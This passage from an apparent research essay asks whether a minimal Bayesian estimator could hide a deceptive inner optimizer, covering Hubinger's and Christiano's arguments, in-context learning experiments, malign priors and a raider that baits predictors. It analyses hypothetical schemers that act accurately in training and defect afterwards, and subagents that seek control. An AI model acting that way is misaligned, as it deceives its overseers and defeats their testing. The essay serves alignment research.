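Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for a table. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, which is bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads towards the bottom. If the set contains every such function, he would be surprised if the fastest method were not something like gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill. Even for a large finite set, finding the right entry in a huge table might take longer than gradient descent. In a footnote to his post, he reasons that as the number of problems increases, a learner's time per problem stays the same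 while a table keeps growing.

Shah agreed that a table can't handle infinitely many inputs, though he noted that real inputs are always finite. He still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, partly because of an intuition that general-purpose optimization is very inefficient when the inputs have any reasonable structure. He saw learning as what you do when you don't know enough about a problem to write down the heuristics immediately.

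The convex example shows that a general method can beat a table, but not that the method is dangerous. Such a search returns a point, which can't plan any more than a fitted line can.

### Where a table stops being cheaper

Hubinger gives no figures for the crossover, but a counting argument gives a rough one. Each gate in a circuit of s gates can take each of its two inputs from about s places. Renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit, and allowing for this leaves about s · log2 s bits of choice in the whole design. If the circuit stores N answers of 8 bits each, and the answers have nothing to do with one another, those choices have to encode 8N bits. The number of gates is therefore roughly

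s ≈ 8N / log2(8N).

Suppose a general reasoner takes 10^12 gates. A table reaches that size at about 5.7 trillion queries, so the reasoner is smaller than the table only when there are more queries than that. Even 43 yes-or-no facts are enough to pass that number, because a context that settles them can take 2^43 forms, or nearly nine trillion.

Allowing some error helps the table a little. If each answer may be off by up to 0.05, the circuit can round it to one of ten values. This takes 3.3 bits per answer instead of 8 and moves the crossover to nearly 14 trillion queries.

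The assumption that the answers are unrelated needs a much larger correction. All the answers come from one posterior, and a circuit can use any pattern among them to save gates. Suppose a packet of seeds has an unknown sprouting rate, with all rates equally likely initially. If k of the m seeds in the context sprouted, the next one sprouts with probability (k + 1)/(m + 2). With 50 seeds there are 2^50 possible contexts, and a table of unrelated answers for them would need about 1.7 × 10^14 gates. A circuit that counts the sprouted seeds and looks up one of 51 answers needs around a thousand.

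The seed counter learns, since its answer changes with the data exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But it doesn't compare candidate models, so it can't pick one that plans. A query set can therefore be full of learning problems that the smallest circuit doesn't need search to solve.

Most questions are neither as regular as the seeds nor as patternless as random digits, and this leaves room for Shah's heuristics. A heuristic answers a whole family of similar questions with a few gates and some error. Suppose, purely for illustration, that questions come in families of 10^9, that a heuristic for one family takes 10^6 gates, and that the reasoner still takes 10^12. The circuits then have these sizes:

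| Queries | Lookup table | Heuristics | General reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^8 | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 10^15 | 10^12 |

The heuristics become as large as the reasoner at 10^15 queries, about 175 times as many as it takes for the table to do so. Shah's expectation can thus hold long after the table has outgrown the reasoner, but it too fails if new families keep arriving and the reasoner can handle them without getting larger. Assuming that the reasoner stays the same size favors it, because harder families would presumably need a larger one.

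The smallest circuit might also combine the methods, using heuristics for the common families of questions and a general reasoner for the rest. It would need the reasoner only if getting the remaining questions wrong would push its error above the permitted limit. If it combined them, Shah and Hubinger would both be partly right, and the reasoner would handle the unusual questions, whose answers testers are least likely to have checked.

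### What a search costs

A circuit can carry out t steps of computation with at most about t² gates, and better constructions need only a little more than t. The number of gates in a table of answers to all n-bit queries grows roughly as 2^n. A search whose running time also grows exponentially with n may therefore need about as many gates as a table of its results. It needs fewer gates than the table if it runs much faster than this, and more if it runs slower.

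For queries of 40 bits with 8-bit answers, a lookup table takes about 2 × 10^11 gates. A search that tries a million candidates at 1,000 gates each takes 10^9 gates, 200 times fewer than the table. Searching all 2^40 candidates at the same rate takes about 10^15 gates, thousands of times more than the table. So a minimal circuit may well contain modest searches, but it would not contain a search that takes more gates than storing its results.

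Memorizing the results of a search can be safer than running it. A table gives the same answers as the search, including any bad ones, on the queries it covers, but it need not store answers to queries that carry no weight. Its output on those queries is arbitrary, like the lone OR gate's output on the pair (1, 1), whereas a planner found by search would still choose its outputs there.

### Networks that learn while they answer

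Experiments have shown that trained networks can learn from data in their input. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to approximate Bayesian answers directly. They call the result a prior-data fitted network. At each training step, they draw a task from a prior, draw a dataset for that task, and hide some labels. The network receives the rest of the dataset and gives a probability distribution for each hidden label. For each one, the loss is −log q(y | x, D), where D is the visible data, x is the new case, and q(y | x, D) is the probability the network gave to the true label y.

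Müller and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the average loss measures how far the network's distribution is from the true Bayesian distribution. A network flexible enough to represent the Bayesian distribution therefore outputs that distribution when its average loss is as low as possible. After training, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a new dataset as input, and the network answers in a single pass.

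To check the answers, they first used Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose exact posterior a computer can calculate. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, even for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. They then made features of the functions, such as smoothness, uncertain, so the exact posterior could not be computed. The network came closer to the true posterior than the two standard methods they tried. It was more than 200 times faster than one and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the other, a sampling method called NUTS.

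Later work has widened the range of problems. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a version for tables of data, in *Nature*. *α-PFN* (2026) builds on TabPFN's architecture, which encodes each cell of a table separately, whereas the original design could handle only numbers of columns that appeared in its training data. *Transformers can do Bayesian Clustering* (2025) applies the method to sorting unlabelled data into groups, another problem for which exact inference is generally intractable. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) explains that training on datasets of many sizes lets one network handle both short and long contexts.

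These networks do something very close to what a posterior estimator must do when given a list of examples. But a system can learn from the list without going through hypotheses one by one. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that prior-data fitted networks predict directly from the dataset and never explicitly approximate the posterior over hypotheses.

To find out how a transformer learns from its input, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, looked at a case simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on N examples (x_i, y_i), with step size η. Its prediction for a new input x is then

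ŷ = (η/N) · Σ y_i (x_i · x).

With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a step size of 0.4, the prediction for x = 5 is 0.2 × (3 × 5 + 6 × 10) = 15, which is correct if y = 3x. A transformer's attention layers compute similar sums. Each layer compares the new item with every earlier item and adds up contributions weighted by how well they match. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, a step that normally rescales these comparisons, and proved that a single layer can then reproduce one step of gradient descent exactly.

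They then tested whether training finds this solution. In most of their experiments, each task had 10 examples with 10 inputs each, and a new random linear rule generated the outputs, so no task was repeated. Across five runs, a trained single layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, and its predictions almost exactly matched the step's. Weights halfway between the trained layer and the hand-built one worked just as well. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

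Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers and stress that training to predict correctly was enough to produce them. They expect their findings to explain only a limited part of how full transformers learn in context.

The exact mechanism varies. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the construction to networks that predict the next item of a sequence, and shows that stacking many suitable layers can lead to the least-squares fit. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a one-layer network trained on sequences in which each item is a fixed matrix times the previous one. It proves that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent.

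This is good evidence that training for accuracy on many tasks can produce learning inside a network, but weak evidence that it produces the kind of search Hubinger's argument needs. The inner model in von Oswald's main experiments is a linear rule with ten weights, and no setting of those weights makes it a planner. The training also used an endless supply of new tasks, and with fewer tasks a network might memorize them instead.

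### Gradient descent does not select the smallest circuit

Developers fix the size of a network before training, and in a standard network every part then runs on every query. Removing a useless computation therefore saves no compute, so gradient descent does not directly favor removing it. This weakens both Christiano's pruning argument and Hubinger's argument when they are applied to trained networks. In the example with mushrooms, rivers and bridges, the deceptive learner was selected only because it was smaller than the honest alternatives. A network with spare capacity could hold any of them, so something other than size would determine which one training produced.

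*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training will usually favour something other than a search. The standard argument for inner search, that a search procedure is a very compact description of a complicated policy, matters only if the selection process rewards short descriptions. Gradient descent does so weakly, if at all. It adjusts a computation with a fixed budget, for instance 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. A search uses part of that budget, leaving less for improving the policy in other ways. The result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", which is similar to what Shah expected of the fastest program.

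When a commenter asked how this fits with Hubinger's post, the essay's author replied that the two are mostly independent, because Hubinger shows what follows if search is the most efficient method, while the author denies that it is for modern tasks and networks. The disagreement is therefore about premise 1. The author added that gradient descent favours small weights instead of small circuits, and that one could probably adapt Hubinger's construction to this.

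The essay makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut works as well as searching. Arbitrary queries include such domains. For example, deciding whether an unfamiliar formula has a solution is a lot like solving a random maze, so an estimator that has to do well on many formulas could benefit from using part of its limited computation to search.

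Some of the dispute comes from the word "search". In the essay, it means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, and its author would not call five steps of gradient descent very search-like. By that standard, von Oswald's networks learn without searching, though they do search by Hubinger's broader standard. The narrower definition is useful for predicting what training will produce, but it is a poor guide to danger, because ordinary training could still produce a planner by adjusting one network step by step, without comparing many finished candidates.

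The Scientist AI does some of its search by design. Its hypothesis generator, which Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer, proposes a few statements, and the Predictor then estimates their probabilities. The system can average its answer over several such proposals. This moves part of the reasoning out of the network and into sentences that people can read. But each estimate answers a further query, and the network still has to produce it in a single pass, so any learning that the query requires happens inside the network.

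## When would that internal reasoning have aims of its own?

Hubinger's second premise requires the inner search to return a deceptive model on at least one task. A circuit can run a very large search without any part of it preferring one state of the world to another. For a posterior estimator, we can distinguish four cases. The circuit may contain only an inference engine, which scores hypotheses. It may simulate an agent because the query is about that agent. It may find, and rely on, a hypothesis in which a strategic agent produces the data. Or part of the circuit may decide how to allocate the circuit's computation, and pursue a goal in doing so. The circuit can give wrong answers in all four cases, but for different reasons and on different queries.

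### Search with nothing to steer

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* responds to Hubinger and his co-authors, who had counted only systems that search internally as optimizers. Demski thinks the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is, and then try another, so only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile cannot fly several paths and keep the best, so every course correction matters.

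A system can select or control without doing both. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without comparing options, and a program that ranks a million possible causes of a fever selects without controlling anything. A chess program does both, because it chooses each move in the real game by examining many possible games. Demski considers such a program clearly agent-like, though he suspects the threshold is somewhat lower. He has no formal definition, and each one he tries has trouble with some case. Evolution, for instance, selects among organisms but never reaches a final result.

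An inference engine only selects among the hypotheses it tries, so it goes wrong when the right one is missing. If a mushroom's toxicity depends on three features together and the engine tries only rules with one or two, it will misjudge the mushrooms for which the third feature matters, perhaps with great confidence.

Such errors are most likely on queries that need more computation than the engine can do, such as questions about programs and formulas, and on queries with too little weight to affect its score. The errors can be serious, but no process selected them for their effects. An inference engine of this kind therefore does not satisfy premise 2, however much it learns from the context. But to score a hypothesis, the engine has to work out what that hypothesis predicts, and some hypotheses are about agents.

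### Queries about agents

To estimate the probability that a customer will accept a second offer, a good estimator may have to work out what the customer wants and how she would try to get it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that any system able to simulate people's means-end reasoning contains that ability itself, and that the ability would probably find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter try to refute this argument, and five others that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025).

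Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails, the routine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers are made because nothing presses the keys. The plan could take effect by itself only if the available actions were writing values into the memory of the machine running the routine. The circuit does not need to supply the routine with those actions to predict a customer.

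A simulated agent therefore does no harm as long as the circuit uses its output only as evidence of what the agent would do. It can do harm when the circuit uses the output to answer a different question. Suppose the query is about a car's true mileage, and the way to answer it with the least computation is to simulate what the salesman would say. The answer then serves the salesman's aims. This risk arises for questions of fact where the word of someone with a stake in the answer is usually a good guide. The Scientist AI's separation of facts from assertions is meant to prevent this confusion between what someone would say and what is true.

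A small circuit may also simulate an agent that is more competent than the real one. One reply to *Open question* describes an agent whose output is replaced by something random 5 percent of the time. Modelling this noise doesn't help a circuit that only has to guess the output, so the smallest circuit leaves it out and pursues the agent's goals more efficiently than the noisy agent does. An estimator that reports probabilities can include the noise with few extra gates, by assigning the intended output a probability of about 0.95. But human mistakes are less regular than random noise, and a circuit might save gates by treating a person as an ideal planner.

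David Krueger raised a similar worry about imitation learners in 2019, because doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that it is simpler to assume people always act like people than to assume they act like perfect planners in a few contexts. They add that no one has ever taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task. For a minimal circuit, this reply works only where mistakes about people affect the score. On queries that have no weight in the score, the circuit can use whichever model is smaller.

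Cohen and Hutter's general argument for safety is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of one. This argument does not cover an estimator that answers arbitrary questions, because some of those questions are about agents unlike any human. Cohen and Hutter point out that a novelist's story about a superintelligence contains no working plan for taking over the world, because the novelist could not devise one. But if the estimator is told to assume that a far more capable planner wrote the text, an accurate answer might help to reconstruct a plan that works. The danger would then come from the question, since the estimator would have answered it correctly.

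### An opponent who plays differently in training

Another reply to Christiano's post proposes a counterexample in which the agent being predicted is an adversary. We play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so during training it imitates an agent that looks for the strategy whose best response has the strongest counter-response.

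Suppose a raider attacks each night from the north, south or east, and we can guard one side. The invented figures below are our gains:

| We guard | Raider comes from the north | From the south | From the east |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| South | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| East | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If we expect the raider from the north, our best response is to guard the north, and the raider can then do the most damage by attacking from the east, which loses us 10 points a night. If we had learned to expect it from the south, we would guard the south and lose only 2 points to an attack from the east. If we had learned to expect it from the east, we would later lose only 1. The raider therefore comes from the north during training and loses a point every night, so after 100 nights we are 100 points ahead. It then switches to the east while the circuit still predicts the north, and we lose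 those 100 points in ten nights.

With one fixed table, the smallest circuit that predicts the training moves outputs "north" and contains no agent. The example therefore needs a new table each night, supplied as part of the input. To predict the bait, the circuit may then have to search as the imitated agent does: find our best response to each route, find the worst thing that could happen to that response, and pick the route with the largest loss. The objective of this search is our loss. The search gives accurate predictions during training and, afterwards, the predictions that expose us to the largest loss. This meets the definition of deception, although no part of the circuit has to detect that training is over.

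Part of the usual objection remains, because Christiano excluded problems that have a goal-directed reasoner built into them, and this problem includes an adversary from the start. But the exclusion is harder to defend for an estimator that answers arbitrary questions, since its ordinary work will include questions about strategic agents such as fraudsters, rival firms and enemy armies. The example's conclusion covers only those questions, so it gives no reason to expect bait in answers about other subjects, such as mushrooms.

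### Hypotheses that contain strategists

A strategic agent could also affect an answer about mushrooms or a dam if the inner search relied on a hypothesis in which such an agent produces the data. Xu raises this worry about simplicity priors, where the strategic agents are the inhabitants of a universe with a simple description. They would reproduce past data accurately so that the hypothesis kept its weight, and would make a false prediction only when they could gain from it. Wrong answers would therefore be rare and would occur on queries where someone is about to act on the answer.

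How much damage such a hypothesis does depends on whether the search averages over hypotheses or picks one. Suppose a malign hypothesis has 0.3 of the weight and assigns probability 1 to a dam being safe. Seven honest hypotheses have 0.1 each, and each assigns 0.5. Averaging gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A search that returns only the heaviest hypothesis gives 1, even though honest hypotheses have most of the weight. In general, malign hypotheses with total weight m can move an average by at most m, but they can move the answer of a search that picks one hypothesis from 0 to 1.

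This matters because a search that uses little compute will probably pick a single hypothesis. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is a post that introduces a method for limiting what hidden optimizers could do in imitation learning. One commenter on it compares training a network to looking for the single most probable hypothesis, and expects efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time.

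The same discussion compares how many errors the two methods can make. If there are 1,000 equally weighted models, one of them true and each of the others wrong on a different question, a method that follows one model at a time could be wrong 999 times before only the true model is left. Averaging gives the wrong answer a weight of 0.001 on the first question, and its total loss over all the questions cannot exceed log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. The reply in that discussion is that this pattern of failures is "pretty preposterous" in the real world, at least at the beginning, because a typical observation would rule out a large share of the wrong models at once.

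It is less clear whether malign hypotheses would have much weight. Christiano's case depends on the fact that a complete hypothesis has to specify the laws of a universe, where in that universe the data come from, and how to read them off. The last two parts, called "bridge rules", can take many bits. If that universe's inhabitants concentrate on places where predictions matter, a hypothesis about them might identify the source of the data in fewer bits than a plain description of the world does.

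Cohen and Hutter object that the inhabitants face the same difficulty, since they too have to hit on the right place. They also propose a rival hypothesis that leaves the inhabitants out and says directly that the data come from some important and exploitable place. Suppose it takes d bits to define "important and exploitable", b bits to describe a universe whose inhabitants choose such places and broadcast from them, and k bits to single out the actual place. The lengths are

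direct hypothesis: d + k
hypothesis with inhabitants: b + k.

The k bits don't affect the comparison. If d is 20 bits less than b, the direct hypothesis has about a million times as much weight. Cohen and Hutter think d is much smaller than b, because the inhabitants would have to be intelligent and also willing to try the scheme even though it would use a lot of resources and probably fail, and they couldn't check whether it had worked.

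They do not calculate either length, however, and it might take fewer bits to specify a universe that contains people who can recognize important places than to define importance. Similarly, the rules of the Game of Life are far shorter than a description of most of the patterns they produce. Their reply weakens the argument considerably but does not refute it. A minimal circuit offers some further protection, since its search could rely on a malign hypothesis only if it could work out with little computation what the inhabitants would broadcast.

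### Does good prediction require goals?

The fourth case, a reasoner with goals about its own computation, can arise without any agents in the query or the hypotheses. For a query about whether a river will flood, a circuit with limited resources cannot examine everything, so some part of it may have to decide whether to work next on the rainfall, the soil or the state of the dams.

Yudkowsky based an argument on this in 2008, which Cohen and Hutter set out in the following steps. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, and those decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining control over humanity and its resources. The part that directs attention will recognize this and try to gain control.

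Demski's essay supports the first steps. He observes that a clever search is itself a kind of controller, because each evaluation uses processing power that the search cannot get back. Some existing algorithms even build a model of which candidates look promising and use it to choose the next one to test. A circuit with a limited number of gates could well contain something similar.

Cohen and Hutter do not dispute that such a "subagent" might exist. They deny that it would seek control. An accurate answer to the present query is a short-term goal, and gaining control pays off mostly over the long term. Their main objection, though, concerns what the subagent believes about its own actions. It could use either of two models:

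- In Model N, its choices affect the rest of the computation, which affects the accuracy of the answer, and nothing after that matters.
- In Model M, the computation takes place in a machine on Earth, and its choices can also affect the world around that machine.

Both models fit the subagent's experience. Engineers take great care to build computers whose intermediate steps don't affect their surroundings, so the subagent's past choices will have had no visible effect outside the computation before an answer came out. A subagent might in principle exploit a hardware flaw, but it would have to do so the first time without any evidence that this was possible. Since Model N is simpler, Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to use it, and a subagent that uses Model N has no reason to look for ways to affect the world outside the computation before it gives an answer.

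Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs extra rules even if the subagent already has a detailed model of Earth, including the computer, for predicting floods. An agent chooses by comparing actions, including those it will not take, but a description of Earth contains only what the computer actually does. To evaluate the alternatives, Model M also needs rules for changing the computer's state for every action under consideration, while Model N needs no such rules for the outside world.

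This is a strong reply to an argument that goes directly from attention to conquest. But it relies on Occam's razor, so it is only as strong as the subagent's own preference for simple beliefs. A subagent built into a minimal circuit gives us another reason to expect Model N, because gates that trace effects beyond the answer don't improve accuracy and a smaller circuit would leave them out. That reason doesn't apply to a subagent found by the inner search because, as Hubinger observed, a small circuit's search need not favour lean models.

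Even a subagent that uses Model N can get answers wrong. It may stop too early, or examine the sources that have usually been informative and neglect the one that matters this time. These mistakes happen on queries where its usual way of allocating computation fails, and they do not serve any goal outside the computation.

### Aims that lead to accuracy and aims that need it

Premise 2 leaves the hidden aim unspecified. Christiano's distinction between upstream and downstream daemons shows how much the demands on the inner search depend on that aim. An upstream aim causes accuracy in the training conditions, while accuracy helps bring about a downstream aim.

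Suppose the inner search returns a flood model that optimizes its answers to match the official river records. Its answers are accurate as long as the records are. If an official falsifies a record, the model still optimizes for a match, so its output serves a goal other than the truth. The model can have this upstream aim without any awareness of training or a long-term plan. A search that selects whatever fits the examples could easily return such a model, since it fits them until someone falsifies a record.

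A downstream aim requires much more, because the model would have to want something in the wider world and understand that accurate answers are a way to get it. A planner that the inner search assembles for one query could infer that it is being judged only from the examples in that query. Christiano added in 2021 that the inner model in Hubinger's counterexample normally does well on new cases of its small task too, and fails only on the test set for the whole circuit. The planner would therefore have to distinguish those tests from queries that resemble training.

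Cohen and Hutter give another argument against downstream aims in networks trained by gradient descent. They argue that during training, the only useful thing a scheming subagent does is approve the output of whatever part computes the right answer. A constant could do the same, so training should replace the subagent with one. This is Christiano's pruning argument, and it has the same weakness when the same machinery does both the approving and the predicting. They also argue that the subagent could not protect its own parameters, because its only real choice is whether to endorse the output, which gives it too little influence over how training changes the network. Neither point applies directly to a planner that exists for a single query, since no training step acts on that planner alone.

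Demski connects this distinction with one of his own. He thinks a downstream daemon is more likely to plan explicitly, which may involve search, and could carry out a deliberate betrayal. An upstream daemon could be more like a thermostat or a plant, which adjusts towards a target without considering alternatives. He thinks such a system might still be severely misaligned, but warns that nobody understands learned optimizers well enough to be confident of this.

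The two kinds of aim also differ in how easily testers can expose them. In the exchange after his post, Christiano notes that the difficult inputs are those a model can easily recognize but testers cannot easily produce, like the factors of RSA-2048 in Hubinger's example. A downstream daemon has a strong reason to wait for such an input, but the flood model has no reason to wait, and testers can expose it by falsifying a few records themselves.

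Christiano remarks that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. If they stayed upstream, he finds it hard to be so pessimistic about simply testing a wider range of cases. Wei Dai answers that a failed test may leave developers with no idea what to do next, while less careful projects overtake them. Their disagreement is partly about what developers would do after a failed test. If an estimator had only upstream aims, testing would at least reveal the problem before the estimator did much harm.

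Premise 2 of Hubinger's argument is therefore fairly plausible if a crude upstream aim is enough, and much less plausible if it requires a schemer. The proof works with either, but the alarming reading of its conclusion depends on the schemer.

### When the posterior itself is at fault

An estimator raises a problem that Hubinger's tasks do not, because its target is a probability distribution that can itself be flawed. Let t be the answer that a sound prior would give to some query. The circuit's answer C then satisfies

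|C − t| ≤ |C − P_n| + |P_n − t|.

The first term on the right is the estimator's error, which Hubinger's argument is about. The second is the error in the target. A perfect estimator makes the first term zero on every query but still reproduces the second in full.

The dam example shows how the two can interact. If the posterior gives the malign hypothesis a weight of 0.3, the correct answer to the query is 0.65, and a circuit that reports 0.65 is not deceptive. A cruder circuit that left out the malign hypothesis would report 0.5, which is closer to the truth even though it is further from the posterior's answer. A circuit that used only the heaviest hypothesis would report 1, adding its own error to the one already in the target.

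Giving weight to strategic agents can be reasonable, since the world contains many of them. Suppose the prior in the raider example gives 0.8 to "always comes from the north" and 0.2 to "comes from the north in training and from the east afterwards". The 100 training nights don't change these weights, because both hypotheses predict them perfectly. The posterior probability of an attack from the east on the first night after training is therefore 0.2. Guarding the north that night would have an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, compared with −0.6 for the east and −0.4 for the south, so we would guard the south to limit our losses.

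If a circuit answers 0 to that query because its score depends only on the training nights, the estimator is at fault. But if the prior had given the second hypothesis only 0.001, the correct posterior would also be 0.001 and we would guard the north. If the raider then came from the east, we would fall into the trap even with a flawless circuit. The posterior gives too little weight to a strategist here and too much in the dam example, and a better circuit would fix neither error.

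Fixing a faulty target requires changing the prior or how people use the posterior. One participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggests a two-part prior that favours laws of physics with short descriptions and bridge rules that are easy to compute. A malign hypothesis would then gain nothing from shorter bridge rules. Another participant finds this approach frightening because an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

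The same discussion gives a rule for yes-or-no predictions that tolerates some malign weight. Let p1 be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict "yes", p0 the total weight of those that predict "no", and ε an upper limit on the total weight of the malign ones. The system answers "yes" if p1 exceeds p0 by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts "no". It answers "no" under the same conditions with "yes" and "no" swapped, and otherwise asks a human. With p1 = 0.55, p0 = 0.30 and ε = 0.1, it can safely answer "yes", because "yes" would still have more weight if every malign hypothesis were removed.

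The method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, where δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This number is small if malign hypotheses have at most ten times the weight of the truth. However, one commenter assigns significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would make the method useless. The dispute over the malign prior is largely about this ratio.

A correct posterior can also be a poor basis for restraining another AI system. A common way to restrain a reward-seeking agent is to penalize it for departing from a predictor of trusted behaviour. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this restraint is unreliable when the predictor is Bayesian. The result concerns agents that act to gain reward, which the Scientist AI's estimator is not supposed to do, but it still matters to anyone who plans to use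 accurate posteriors as a restraint.

None of this makes the circuit deceptive in Hubinger's sense. Bengio and colleagues try to show that few of the estimators training could produce are dangerous, but showing this would not correct a bad posterior. Whether an estimator departs from its posterior to serve a hidden goal is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on which queries count towards its score.

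## Does narrowing the range of questions avoid the problem?

Developers can narrow an estimator's query distribution by weighting it toward a few kinds of question. If Hubinger's argument depends on varied questions, it might not apply to an estimator that only has to answer questions about rivers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests a similar remedy, in which developers would keep each system's tasks highly restricted and build many separate services that together do the work of one general system.

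### A fixed budget spread over many kinds of problem

The paper supports this suggestion with a toy model that measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the system in advance, or the system can supply them itself by searching once it receives the problem.

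Suppose the problems come in N kinds, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a system that can do x bits of optimization whenever it runs costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and training has to divide them among the N kinds. The system's own x bits are available in full for whichever kind comes up. The model assumes that training settles on the value of x that gives each kind the largest total:

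x* = arg max_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ],

where f(x) cannot exceed P.

The paper leaves f unspecified. For illustration, let P be 10,000, and suppose that any search takes 1,000 bits to set up and another 10x² bits to provide x bits of optimization. With N = 20, tuning alone gives each kind 10,000/20 = 500 bits. The best system with a search has x = 1 and gives (10,000 − 1,010)/20 + 1 = 450.5 bits, so training builds no search. With N = 400, tuning alone gives 25 bits. A system with x = 20 gives (10,000 − 5,000)/400 + 20 = 32.5 bits, so training builds a search, which supplies more than half of the total.

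Training effort is scarce in this model, whereas a minimal circuit uses as few gates as possible. But the effect is similar to what happened in the example with mushrooms, rivers and bridges, where dropping the bridges made two built-in models smaller than the learner.

According to the paper, the model makes questionable assumptions. One is that the number of bits a search needs doesn't depend on N, because a search looks much the same in every environment. In practice, a good search exploits the structure of its problem. For example, formulas made of simple if-then rules are easy to solve, although formulas in general are hard. Narrowing the range of questions can therefore reduce the number of bits a search needs, as well as the need for a search. If the 20 kinds had enough in common that a 5-bit search needed only 60 bits instead of 1,250, each kind would get 9,940/20 + 5 = 502 bits,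 and the search would be slightly better than tuning alone.

The paper also concedes that N is vague. Questions about floods could count as one kind of problem or as a separate kind for every river. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by constructing the tasks themselves.

### Networks trained on few tasks and on many

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden rule with eight weights. The network received up to 16 noisy examples of the rule and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The training tasks were a fixed set of M randomly chosen rules, with fresh examples every time. After training, they also tested the network on rules outside the set.

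They compared its predictions with those of two standard methods. One, which we call the memorizer, stores the M training rules and averages their predictions, giving more weight to rules that fit the examples better. The other, ridge regression, fits a new rule to the examples while pulling the rule's coefficients slightly towards zero. Each method gives the exact Bayesian answer for a different prior. The memorizer's prior contains only the M training rules, while the prior for ridge regression covers every rule the random draw could have produced.

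Suppose each rule has a single weight, the slope, and the memorizer has stored slopes of 0.5 and 1. A new task has a slope of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, and the context contains ten examples with x = 1 and y = 2. The memorizer estimates a slope of 1, the closest stored value. Ridge regression gives 20/(10 + 0.25), or about 1.95.

The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the memorizer, so it did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of more data per task reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more data made the network more like the memorizer, or at least less like ridge regression. Above it, more data made the network more like ridge regression, although the memorizer would have scored better on the training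 tasks. A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

The threshold also rose with the difficulty of the tasks, from roughly 16,000 tasks for rules with 8 weights to 33,000 for rules with 16 and 66,000 for rules with 32. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the network, lowered the threshold, while making the small network deeper or wider raised it.

Limiting variety can thus lead a network to rely on solutions it has stored. The memorizer still does more than look up an answer. It compares M stored rules with the examples in the context, which counts as search by Hubinger's broad definition. But training fixes those rules in advance, so developers could in principle find and test each of them. Ridge regression produces a new rule for each context, and nobody can inspect all of those beforehand. If the stored candidates were full models instead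 of linear rules, one of them could still be a planner, but it would have to be learned during training.

The experiments on task diversity show when varied tasks lead a network to learn new tasks from its input, but none of them tests whether, or how often, such learning produces a model with a goal of its own. The models in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, like those in von Oswald's, are linear rules and cannot plan.

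### Is the threshold real?

The threshold was very different in later experiments. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on similar tasks. By the end of training, it was close to the memorizer with 128 tasks or fewer and close to ridge regression with 362 or more. These figures are far below those of Raventós and colleagues, partly because they describe the network at the end of training rather than the direction in which more data pushed it. No particular number of tasks is therefore a safe limit for other systems.

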